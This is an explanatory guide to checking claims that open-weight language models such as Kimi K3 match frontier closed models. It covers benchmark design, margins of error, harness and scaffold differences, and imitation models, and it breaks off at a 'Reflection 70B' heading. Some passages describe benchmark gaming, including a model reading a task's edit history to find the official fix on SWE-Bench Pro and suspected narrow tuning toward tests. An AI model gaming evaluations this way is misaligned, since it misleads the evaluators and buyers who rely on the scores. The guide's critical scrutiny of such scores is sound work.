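# How to Judge Claims That an Open AI Model Matches the Frontier

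## What "matching the frontier" means and who has claimed it

An open-weight language model is one that anyone can download and run. Since 2023, companies, hobbyists and commentators have repeatedly claimed that these models match the best ones that firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell as a service. Some of these claims were badly wrong, and others were nearly right. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how people build and score the models, and of who makes the claims and why.

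### Weights, fine-tuning and what makes a model open

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building the answer piece by piece. The function's output depends on numbers called parameters or weights. They start out random, and each training step adjusts them so that the function predicts an enormous body of text slightly better. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill at least 1.4 terabytes at four bits each.

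A developer who publishes that file has made an open-weight model, or "open model". Anyone with the hardware can then run it, study it and alter it, and nobody can recall it. The hardware needed can be substantial. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends a system of 64 or more AI chips. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Outsiders reach it through an app or a programming interface, and the developer can filter their requests, change the model or withdraw it.

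"Open" means less here than "open source" does. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A model's weights can also be published after its launch. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, so the first headlines about an open model equalling the frontier were about a model that outsiders could use only through Moonshot's own service.

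Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, on far less data than the original training used. The developer may give the model example answers to copy, or let it attempt tasks and reinforce whatever led to success, which is called reinforcement learning. Anyone who holds the weights can do either. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on 23 October 2026, is K3 after much more of this training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The gains were very uneven. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives independent results. The score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, but from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines.

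### Benchmarks and three ways to rank models

Those two tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a scoring rule. A program called a harness gives the model every question, collects the answer and applies the rule. It may compare a multiple-choice answer with an answer key, or run the model's code against a series of tests. The score is usually the percentage the model gets right. For tasks that take many steps, the model also needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools such as a command line and feeds the results back to it.

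These surrounding programs affect a model's score. Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis got 67%, about one point higher, which was enough to put K3.1 Pro in the lead.

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one benchmark or by an average over several. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, one of the most quoted in 2026, is an average whose makers choose the ingredients and their shares. In July agent tasks (tasks in which the model acts over many steps) and short programming problems made up 58% of it, by the count of the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

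In a preference arena, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site turns many such votes into ratings, roughly as chess federations do with game results. The best-known site is Arena. There is no answer key, so the ratings measure which replies people like.

A capability index is a single number that comes out of a statistical model. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assumes that they produce the score together:

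predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. If the slope is 0.1, for example, and capability exceeds difficulty by 10 points, it predicts 73%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A model can therefore get a rating without taking every benchmark, and 60% on a hard benchmark raises the rating more than 60% on an easy one. Despite its name, the Intelligence Index is instead a weighted average, so it belongs with the leaderboards.

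The frontier is the best performance of any publicly available model at a given date. Unreleased models do not count, although they may be better. "Matching" the frontier is ambiguous because the frontier moves. An open model may equal the best closed model of the day or one that was the best some months earlier, in which case the time between their releases is its lag. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could look current even if it fell short of both.

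Writers also slide between open against closed and China against the United States. The two comparisons overlap, since the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, but they are different. Alibaba for years kept its largest models closed, as the newsletter Interconnects points out. And in early December 2026 the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, stood about three months behind the best Chinese one by the measure of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

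### Who makes the claims and who acts on them

Companies make claims about matching the frontier when they launch models. Moonshot AI was fairly careful about K3, writing of "frontier-level performance" but conceding in the same post that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It later wrote that K3.1 Pro "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models". The press was bolder about K3, and one day after its launch Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the commanding American lead gone. Hobbyists make claims for models they have fine-tuned or merged, usually by citing a rank. The hosts of leaderboards and arenas rarely speak of parity, but companies, the press and hobbyists quote their rankings, often within hours of a release.

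Almost everyone who makes or judges these claims has a stake in them. Interconnects, whose author has built open models, observes that developers gain by exaggerating their models' abilities, while their competitors gain by exaggerating the risks. Many of the people who guide the discussion also have reasons to talk open models down, while Mozilla campaigns for open software. Franzen reports that allegations of paid influencer promotion spread on X after the launch of K3.1 Pro.

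People who act on these claims have money or security at stake. K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5 per unit of text, so a buyer who believes the two models are equally good can save a lot by choosing K3.1 Pro. A firm that runs the weights on its own machines also keeps control of its data. Liu (2026) reported in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* that K3 revived investors' doubts about whether the American laboratories can earn back what they spend.

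The length of the lag matters for several government decisions. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and a Chinese model close to the frontier raises the question of what those restrictions achieve. The Commerce Department has considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on a trade blacklist, according to Axios reporting quoted by Interconnects. Opponents of regulation also used K3, and Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how it strengthened the position of David Sacks, the former White House AI chief.

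A closed developer can refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, but once a model's weights are public, users can remove such refusals by fine-tuning. Open models' lag behind the frontier is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare before an ability spreads without controls. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Governments may restrict trade needlessly if they believe an inflated claim, or leave hospitals and power companies unprepared if they dismiss a true one.

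### A short history of the claims

In early 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model became public. Within weeks, university groups and hobbyists were fine-tuning it on answers collected from OpenAI's models. Vicuna was one of these imitation models, and its developers claimed that it reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by another OpenAI model.

Llama 2 followed in July. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combines four benchmarks from that period into one score, on a scale where the best result of the period on each benchmark counts as 100. The largest Llama 2 scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was no longer OpenAI's best model, scored 75.7.

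That same year, the company Hugging Face opened its Open LLM Leaderboard. Well into 2024, hobbyists competed for the top places with fine-tuned models and merges, which combine the weights of existing models with no further training. Meanwhile, larger open models really were catching up. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo with 86 on the combined score, and in December, DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came within a point and a half of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

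By then OpenAI had moved the frontier with o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a long series of steps before it answers, which it released in preview in September 2024. DeepSeek released an open counterpart, R1, in January 2025. R1 was about 12 points behind o1 on the combined score that Cloutier and colleagues built for this second period, compared with a gap of almost 36 points at the start of the first. Share prices fell sharply after its release. Cloutier and colleagues nevertheless say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely too sweeping. They contrast it with newer open models such as Kimi K3, which in their view can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar.

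The researchers see a repeating cycle. A closed lab finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, others work out how it was done, and the gap closes in about half the time it took before. The evidence for this pattern covers three periods and depends on benchmarks the researchers chose partly by taste.

Kimi K3 arrived in the third period, that of agents. It was the largest open model so far and came third on the Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Interconnects contrasts it with R1, saying that DeepSeek had been very quick to adopt a new method, whereas Moonshot had competed at the ordinary work of scaling up data, training and tools. Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distillation, meaning training their models on the output of Anthropic's models. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance,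 according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*.

K3.1 Pro came three months later and ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

### Three readings of the present gap

Some observers say that open models have nearly caught up with closed ones. The best-known statement is "China has caught up in frontier AI", a July 2026 report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) quotes him as saying that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag and that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks". Fedasiuk compares countries, but the Chinese model he cites is open. Mozilla made the claim about open models directly in September, when it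 declared that they had caught up on capability and price. By its own figures, however, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points, and the gap reopened with every round of releases.

"Weeks" was a defensible estimate of the lag in July. Even scaling01, who rejects the conclusion, gets a lag of about six weeks from the Intelligence Index. The dispute is over whether that index measures the right thing and how long the lag stayed that short.

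A more cautious view is that open models trail the frontier by some months and will probably continue to. Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months after K3, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for the first part of 2026, and Raschka found a gap of three months for K3.1 Pro on 3 December. Estimates of China's lag behind the United States tend to be higher. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts it at six to nine months.

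People who hold this view expect the gap to close and reopen, because catching up takes fewer resources than going first and the leaders keep improving. Interconnects considers the gap useful because it gives society time to prepare for what will soon be freely available, but warns that this time is short whether it is three months or nine. Extrapolating from past results can mislead. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and projected a gap of zero for the same day for which Raschka later found a gap of three months. Dborin had warned against taking the date seriously, since the average lag across 18 benchmarks was barely shrinking.

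A third group thinks public scores hide a larger gap. Scaling01 argues that Moonshot's choice of benchmarks for K3's launch flattered the model, and that the Intelligence Index favours skills that are easy to train for. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than an OpenAI model seven months older. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and so a competitor, finds K3 brittle in a way that suggests training aimed at the benchmarks (*Import AI 465*). Cloutier and colleagues have less reason to criticise K3, which beat Fable 5 on their own combined score, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. Moonshot itself concedes a "noticeable gap in user experience".

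Part of this argument has since been tested. In July scaling01 wrote that nobody would be talking of a catch-up if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both came out, and K3.1 Pro then ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index and drew level with Fable 5.1 on Raschka's measure about two months after that model's release. The prediction therefore failed on the averages. Yet in Moonshot's own table, K3.1 Pro scores 38.1 on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, against 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. A model can have a good average and still trail by 30 points on one kind of work, and the sceptics say this happens more widely.

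### The checks, in order

Someone who meets a claim of parity can work through it as follows. The same steps apply to the scores that closed developers publish.

1. State the claim exactly: which model, against which rival, on what, and when.
2. Repeat the score, or find someone independent who has.
3. Look for contamination, meaning test questions or close copies of them in the training data.
4. Find out whether the model is a merge, and what its place on a leaderboard rests on.
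5. Look for narrow tuning, which raises benchmark scores more than the ability behind them.
6. Read arena votes as a record of what people prefer.
7. Test the model on questions that its developer cannot have seen.
8. Measure the lag in months.
9. Compare the models on long tasks and on hacking.
10. Compare them on new puzzles, images, factual recall and consistency.
11. Find out who uses the model for real work, and what they report.
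12. Weigh the results together and decide whether the gap has closed, and for which uses.

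## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

Nobody can test "matches the frontier" as it stands. It becomes testable when someone writes it out in roughly this form:

> Model A, with these weights, scores within *d* points of model B, released on this date, on these tasks, with these settings and at this cost.

Developers rarely specify every part of a claim in their launch posts, and press reports tend to omit some of what they did specify. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that K3 "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on four tasks, all of which involved rewriting low-level code to run faster on AI chips. Fortune (2026) repeated the phrase as a general claim about the model. Its readers could easily have concluded that K3 was well ahead of Sol, although Moonshot's post put K3 behind Sol overall.

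### Filling in the blanks

The claim needs to give the name and version of the weights. K2.6 and K3 are both called "Kimi", but K3 scores noticeably higher. A result from Moonshot's own service before 27 July applies to the downloadable weights only if the service was running the same model.

The choice of rival can decide the result. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both came out less than two months before K3, but Fable 5 was much stronger. The result can also depend on whether the rival is a model or a service. Anthropic's safeguards send some Fable 5 requests to a weaker model instead, which is called a fallback. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming jobs, but Moonshot AI discloses that Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks. Customers get the fallbacks too, so this is a fair comparison of products, but Fable 5's score is probably too low as a measure of what the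 best closed model can do.

A model's rank can vary by task, even when all the votes come from one site. Visitors to Arena ranked K3 first for building web pages but only level with Sol in the broader text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

Settings include how long the model may think, which tools it has and what the scaffold does for it. On BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, K3 scored 91.2 when its scaffold condensed the record of its work as the record grew long, and 90.4 without this condensing. OpenAI reported the same 90.4 for Sol. Moonshot reported both K3 scores but put only the higher one in the table.

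The claim should include cost, because "as good for less" is a different claim from "as good". Running all the tests in the Intelligence Index on K3 cost $2,437. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price its model as a cheap substitute.

### Vicuna and 90% of ChatGPT's quality

The Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, for around $300. To test the model, the team had GPT-4 write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories. GPT-4 then read Vicuna's answer next to a rival's and gave each a mark out of 10. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, which was 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The team rounded this to "more than 90%" in its announcement and described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote.

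The percentage depends heavily on how GPT-4 scores answers. In the same test, plain LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions, scored 513 points to Vicuna's 694. By the same arithmetic, LLaMA had 74% of Vicuna's quality, although GPT-4 judged Vicuna's answer better on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna's 92% therefore need not mean that it was close to ChatGPT. The question-by-question comparison in the same post is more informative. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on 45% of questions, so ChatGPT won on the other 55%. The team also conceded that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code.

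Two months later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined what this kind of training transfers. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output, most of it from the same source that Vicuna's developers had used. About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which. They judged around 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

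The researchers also gave the models ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, programming and factual recall, and there the imitation models were no better than the LLaMA models they started from. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts from Wikipedia, broad imitation made them worse:

| Training on ChatGPT's output | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
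| About 6,000 examples resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31.

The imitation models had mostly learned style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT itself when asked again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without specialist knowledge or much time could not tell when a confident, tidy answer was wrong. GPT-4 showed the same pattern as a judge, which is direct evidence against Vicuna's method.

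The researchers left programming requests out of the human comparison, tried only simple copying, and could not rule out that ChatGPT had seen some of the benchmark questions in training. Imitation did close much of the gap to ChatGPT on one narrow task, shown in the last row of the table, so the study does not show that imitation always fails. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models, the models that fine-tuning starts from. The later, larger open models were a step in that direction, so the study is poor evidence against a model like K3.

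Stated in full, the claim about Vicuna is that in March 2023, GPT-4 gave Vicuna-13B 92% of the marks it gave ChatGPT on 80 questions that GPT-4 had produced. This is true and anyone can check it, but it is no reason to think the two models were equally capable.

### Counting wins in the Kimi K3 launch table

Moonshot's launch table for K3 listed 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted first places instead and found about seven for K3, with Fable 5 taking the most. It is therefore fair to say either that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks or that it came first on about seven.

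A count of wins gives some evidence of which model is better. If two models were equally good and each benchmark were a coin toss, each model would win between 12 and 23 of the 35 benchmarks about 96% of the time. K3's 30 wins over Opus 4.8 are far outside that range, so K3 was very likely the better model on this set of tasks. Its 19 wins over Sol are about what we would expect if the two were equally good. Its 12 wins over Fable 5 are at the bottom of the range, which fits Moonshot's admission that K3 trailed Fable 5.

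The coin-toss calculation assumes that the benchmarks are independent and that nobody picked them with the result in mind. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agent tasks. scaling01 points out that the list lacked tests of very long documents, serious mathematics, hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as any measure of how much text a model has to generate to reach an answer. Moonshot's later table has 45 benchmarks, some of them new. K3 leads Opus 4.8 on 43 of 45, Sol on 30 of 44 and Fable 5 on 15 of 41 (some scores are missing). Its share of wins over Sol rose from 54% to 68%, largely because the list had changed. K3 came first on an added test of long documents, so filling a gap in the list does not always lower the developer's standing.

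A count also leaves out the size of each win. In the longer table, six of K3's 15 leads over Fable 5 are one point or less. The smallest, 34.8 against 34.7 on a spreadsheet test, counts as much as K3's deficit of almost eight points on OSWorld 2.0, where the model operates a computer through its screen.

The test conditions also differed. Moonshot ran K3 mostly in its own scaffold, Kimi Code, and its rivals in others, and it took many of the rivals' scores from other sources. These differences did not always favour K3. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot used each rival's best score from any scaffold, and K3 scored half a point below Sol.

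The longer table supports this version of the claim: in July 2026, K3 at maximum effort scored higher than Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on 43 of 45 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, with differing scaffolds. A similar claim about Sol or Fable 5 requires deciding how close scores must be to count as equal.

### How much of a difference is chance

The questions on a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For questions marked right or wrong it is

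SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it beside every score. Moonshot's table does not.

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a good example. In tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The standard errors are

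- √(0.90 × 0.10 / 198) = 2.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro
- √(0.91 × 0.09 / 198) = 2.0 points for Opus 4.6

The standard errors of two separate scores combine to give a standard error for their difference, here √(2.1² + 2.0²), or 2.9 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. Opus scored one point higher, a gap of two questions, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a 7-point lead for Opus to a 5-point lead for DeepSeek.

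Even this can be too optimistic. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, a model tends to get the whole group right or wrong, so the test contains less information than its length suggests. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one.

Comparing the models question by question gives a more precise result. Most questions on a test like this are easy for both models or hard for both, so they don't help show which is better. Suppose both models get 175 of the 198 questions right and both miss 15. Of the remaining eight, Opus alone gets five and DeepSeek alone gets three. The totals are still 91% and 90%, but the margin of error now depends only on the eight questions where the models differ, and it shrinks from about 6 points to about 3. A one-point lead is still too small to separate them, but a four-point lead might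 have been enough. This calculation requires each model's result on every question, which a table of totals does not include.

Finding no difference between two models is also weaker than evidence that they are equal, because a short enough test will fail to separate almost any two models. Someone who claims a match should choose a tolerance in advance, say three points, and show that the whole margin of error for the difference fits inside it. With two separate scores near 90%, that takes about 770 questions even if the scores are identical. Miller reaches a similar figure by a different method and suggests at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks.

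Leaderboards rarely meet this standard. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which one developer's model ranked directly above another's. They report that 391 of these leads were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why saturated benchmarks produce ties

A benchmark is saturated when good models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond is close to saturated. The six models in Moonshot's longer table score between 91.0% and 94.1% on it, a range of about six questions. GLM-5.2, another open model, is 2.9 points behind Sol on GPQA Diamond, which is within the margin of error. But on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, GLM-5.2 scores 46.2 and Sol scores 73.0.

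When the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores are almost bound to be close. If one model misses 6% of the questions and another misses 9%, the second makes 50% more errors, yet the scores differ by only three points. Some of the remaining questions may also have faulty answer keys, in which case even a perfect model could not reach 100%. A tie on such a test is therefore easy for a developer to achieve and should count for little. It is more useful to ask about tests on which the best models still get many questions wrong.

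### The best of many tries

The discussion so far has assumed that each model gets one try. But developers often have many candidate versions, and a leaderboard may have thousands of entries. If people look only at the top score, it will tend to overstate how good the model is, because the highest of many scores is partly luck.

Take *N* entries that are all equally good. Each one's score is its true level plus an error, and the errors follow a bell curve whose width is the standard error. Measured in standard errors, the chance that one entry's error falls below some value *x* is written Φ(*x*). The chance that all *N* fall below *x* is Φ(*x*) multiplied by itself *N* times, provided the errors are independent. This gives the distribution of the highest error, and its average is

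E = ∫ x · N · Φ(x)^(N−1) · φ(x) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve. This is a special case of the formula given by Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*. Anyone who would rather not integrate can use (0.2069 ln(ln *N*) + 0.942)⁴, an approximation from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (journal article). The last column applies the result to models whose true level on GPQA Diamond is 90%:

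| Entries | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | Expected top score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 93% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 97% |

The bell curve is only approximate this close to 100%, but the size of the effect is about right. The best of ten identical models would appear to have gained three points. The figure of 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which found that Meta had privately tested that many variants on a preference arena before it released Llama 4.

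The inflation is usually smaller than this, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong. If the correlation between their scores is *r*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). At a correlation of 0.7, which is typical of the model families that Yang and Chen measured on the leaderboard, the best score among 27 versions is inflated by 1.1 standard errors instead of 2.0. Outsiders can rarely make this correction, because they don't know how many versions a developer tried or how similar they were.

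The highest-scoring of several versions may be better than the rest as well as lucky. Scoring it again on new questions can show whether it is better, because its luck on the first set won't carry over.

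## Repeating the score

Once a claim names its model, test and settings, someone else can run the test again. The second score will rarely match the first exactly, usually for innocent reasons. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs of frontier models released between 2023 and 2025. Most pairs agreed closely, and systematic overstatement was rare. When a rerun is far from the announced score, differences in how each side ran the test are the first thing to check.

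### LLaMA's missing 15 points

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that the largest LLaMA model scored 48.8% on MMLU there, compared with about 64% in Meta's paper. MMLU is a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, each with four options. The low score put LLaMA below Falcon 40B, a smaller open model from Abu Dhabi.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the software. Three programs for running MMLU were in common use, and each had its own way of deciding which answer a model had chosen:

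- The original program, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, looks up the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest.
- HELM, from Stanford, lets the model write its answer and accepts only the correct letter.
- The EleutherAI harness, which the leaderboard used, worked out the probability of each complete answer, letter and text together, and took the highest.

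Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model gives A a higher probability than the other three answer letters, but its most likely next word is "Zygote". The original program gives the model a point and HELM does not. The EleutherAI method multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so the length and phrasing of the options could affect the result.

Hugging Face ran all three programs on the same models (scores in %):

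| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B came first under the EleutherAI harness and third under the other two. Falcon 7B went from slightly ahead of LLaMA 7B to almost ten points behind it, with a score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

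The prompts also differed slightly. For example, the EleutherAI harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". These differences probably mattered less than the method of reading the answer, since later experiments found that such changes barely affect rankings.

Users had meanwhile found another fault, described in the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*. The harness converted the question and answer into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads, in a way that put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. This may explain why LLaMA 65B gained 15 points from the original method while Falcon 40B gained only three. After volunteers corrected the harness, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7%, in line with Meta's paper, and Hugging Face updated the leaderboard.

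Meta's score was sound and nobody had cheated, but for a time anyone who trusted the leaderboard would have concluded that Falcon was the better model. The quickest way to catch such an error is to run a model with a well-established score through the same harness. If the result doesn't match that score either, the harness is the likely cause.

### Prompts, examples and the order of the options

All three programs showed the model five solved questions before the real one. The number of examples and the instructions around them can determine which model scores higher. Mai and Liang's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* describes Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. Gemini scored 90.0% with a method in which the model reasons at length before answering, while the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 came from the plain five-example method. Gemini scored 83.7%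 with the plain method, below GPT-4.

Mai and Liang then reran MMLU on 25 models with prompts that were as uniform as they could make them. All eight closed models scored lower than their developers had reported, by three points on average. The 17 open models scored about half a point higher than reported on average. This is not good evidence that closed developers exaggerate. Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences where the test required a single letter, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction for that model. Independent tests can also disagree. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, Google reported 71.8%, Mai and Liang got 70.0%, and an earlier independent test had found 65.2%.

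Even reordering the answer options can change how models rank. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options on three MMLU subjects and ranked 11 open models before and after. Five models changed rank, including Yi-6B, which fell from third to ninth, and the chat version of Llama 2 13B, which rose from ninth to fifth. Some of this movement is chance, because the standard error with only about 300 questions is almost three points and the models in the middle were close together.

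Their test on the full benchmark is more convincing. Llama 2 7B normally scored 42%. It scored 66% when the researchers moved every correct answer to position A and 23% when they moved them all to D, because it tended to choose A regardless of the question. The stronger Yi-34B varied much less, between 66% and 78%. Across all their experiments, changes to the options or the scoring method shifted models' rankings by up to eight places, while small changes in the wording of the instructions had little effect.

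Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) found in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* that every model they tested lost accuracy when they shuffled the answer options. Tamba (2026) points out in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* that one shuffle cannot separate a preference for certain positions from ordinary noise. Tamba's remedy is to run each question in every possible order, which takes 24 runs for a question with four options.

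### Thinking effort, token budgets and scaffolds

The models in those experiments mostly picked a letter at once. Current models usually reason first, and their developers offer an effort setting that controls how much they reason. The harness also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may produce, including its reasoning.

If the token limit is too low, the model runs out of tokens before it has answered. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) gave 11 open models the same request with a limit of 1,500 tokens and again with 8,000. Eight of them returned unusable, cut-off answers at 1,500 tokens, and all 11 succeeded at 8,000. The test used only one request and a deliberately harsh lower limit, but an evaluation harness would have marked those eight answers wrong even though the models could complete the request.

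The same thing can happen without any change to the harness. During the translation study *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026), a hosted version of Google's open model Gemma 4 began to reason before answering, under the same name. With identical code and prompts, 185 of 300 outputs came back empty. Raising the token limit from 2,048 to 8,192 fixed most of them, but 34 documents still did not finish.

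More effort usually raises a score, but not on every task. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied the effort setting on four open and four closed models. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at the next level up, gaining five tasks and losing eight. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per level, and their repeated runs on another benchmark suggest that such reversals are about as common as chance would produce. These results are a reason to distrust a three-task difference between any two models.

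The number of attempts matters more. Kimi K3 solved 73% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in one attempt at its highest effort. It solved 84% when the researchers had it try each task at low effort, then retry the ones it failed once at the highest effort. A developer could truthfully report either number, as long as the report stated how many attempts the model got and at what effort.

For agent tasks, the computer the model works on is part of the test. SWE-Bench Pro asks models to repair real software, and its original version included the software's edit history, where a model could find the official repair. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at its highest effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's score at the highest effort fell from 77% to 59%. All eight models scored lower on the corrected version. A SWE-Bench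 Pro score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states which version it used.

Technical failures can also lower a score. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in its computing cluster, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. Its system shut down any task that exceeded its allotted resources immediately, and its scores did not match the official leaderboard.

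Scaffolds can make an even larger difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with an especially powerful scaffold and 63% with the benchmark's standard one, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI also changed several numbers in its launch post within hours. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said the higher figure came from an effort level it does not sell. The company told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, scaffold and run.

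These choices can make an open model look worse than it is. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a related programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of its instructions, scaffold and token budget. The difference between CAISI's score for an open model and the score a closed model's developer reports is therefore a poor measure of the gap between the two models. CAISI ran the closed models under the same conditions as the open ones, so comparing its scores with each other is fairer than comparing them with outside numbers.

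### Reflection 70B

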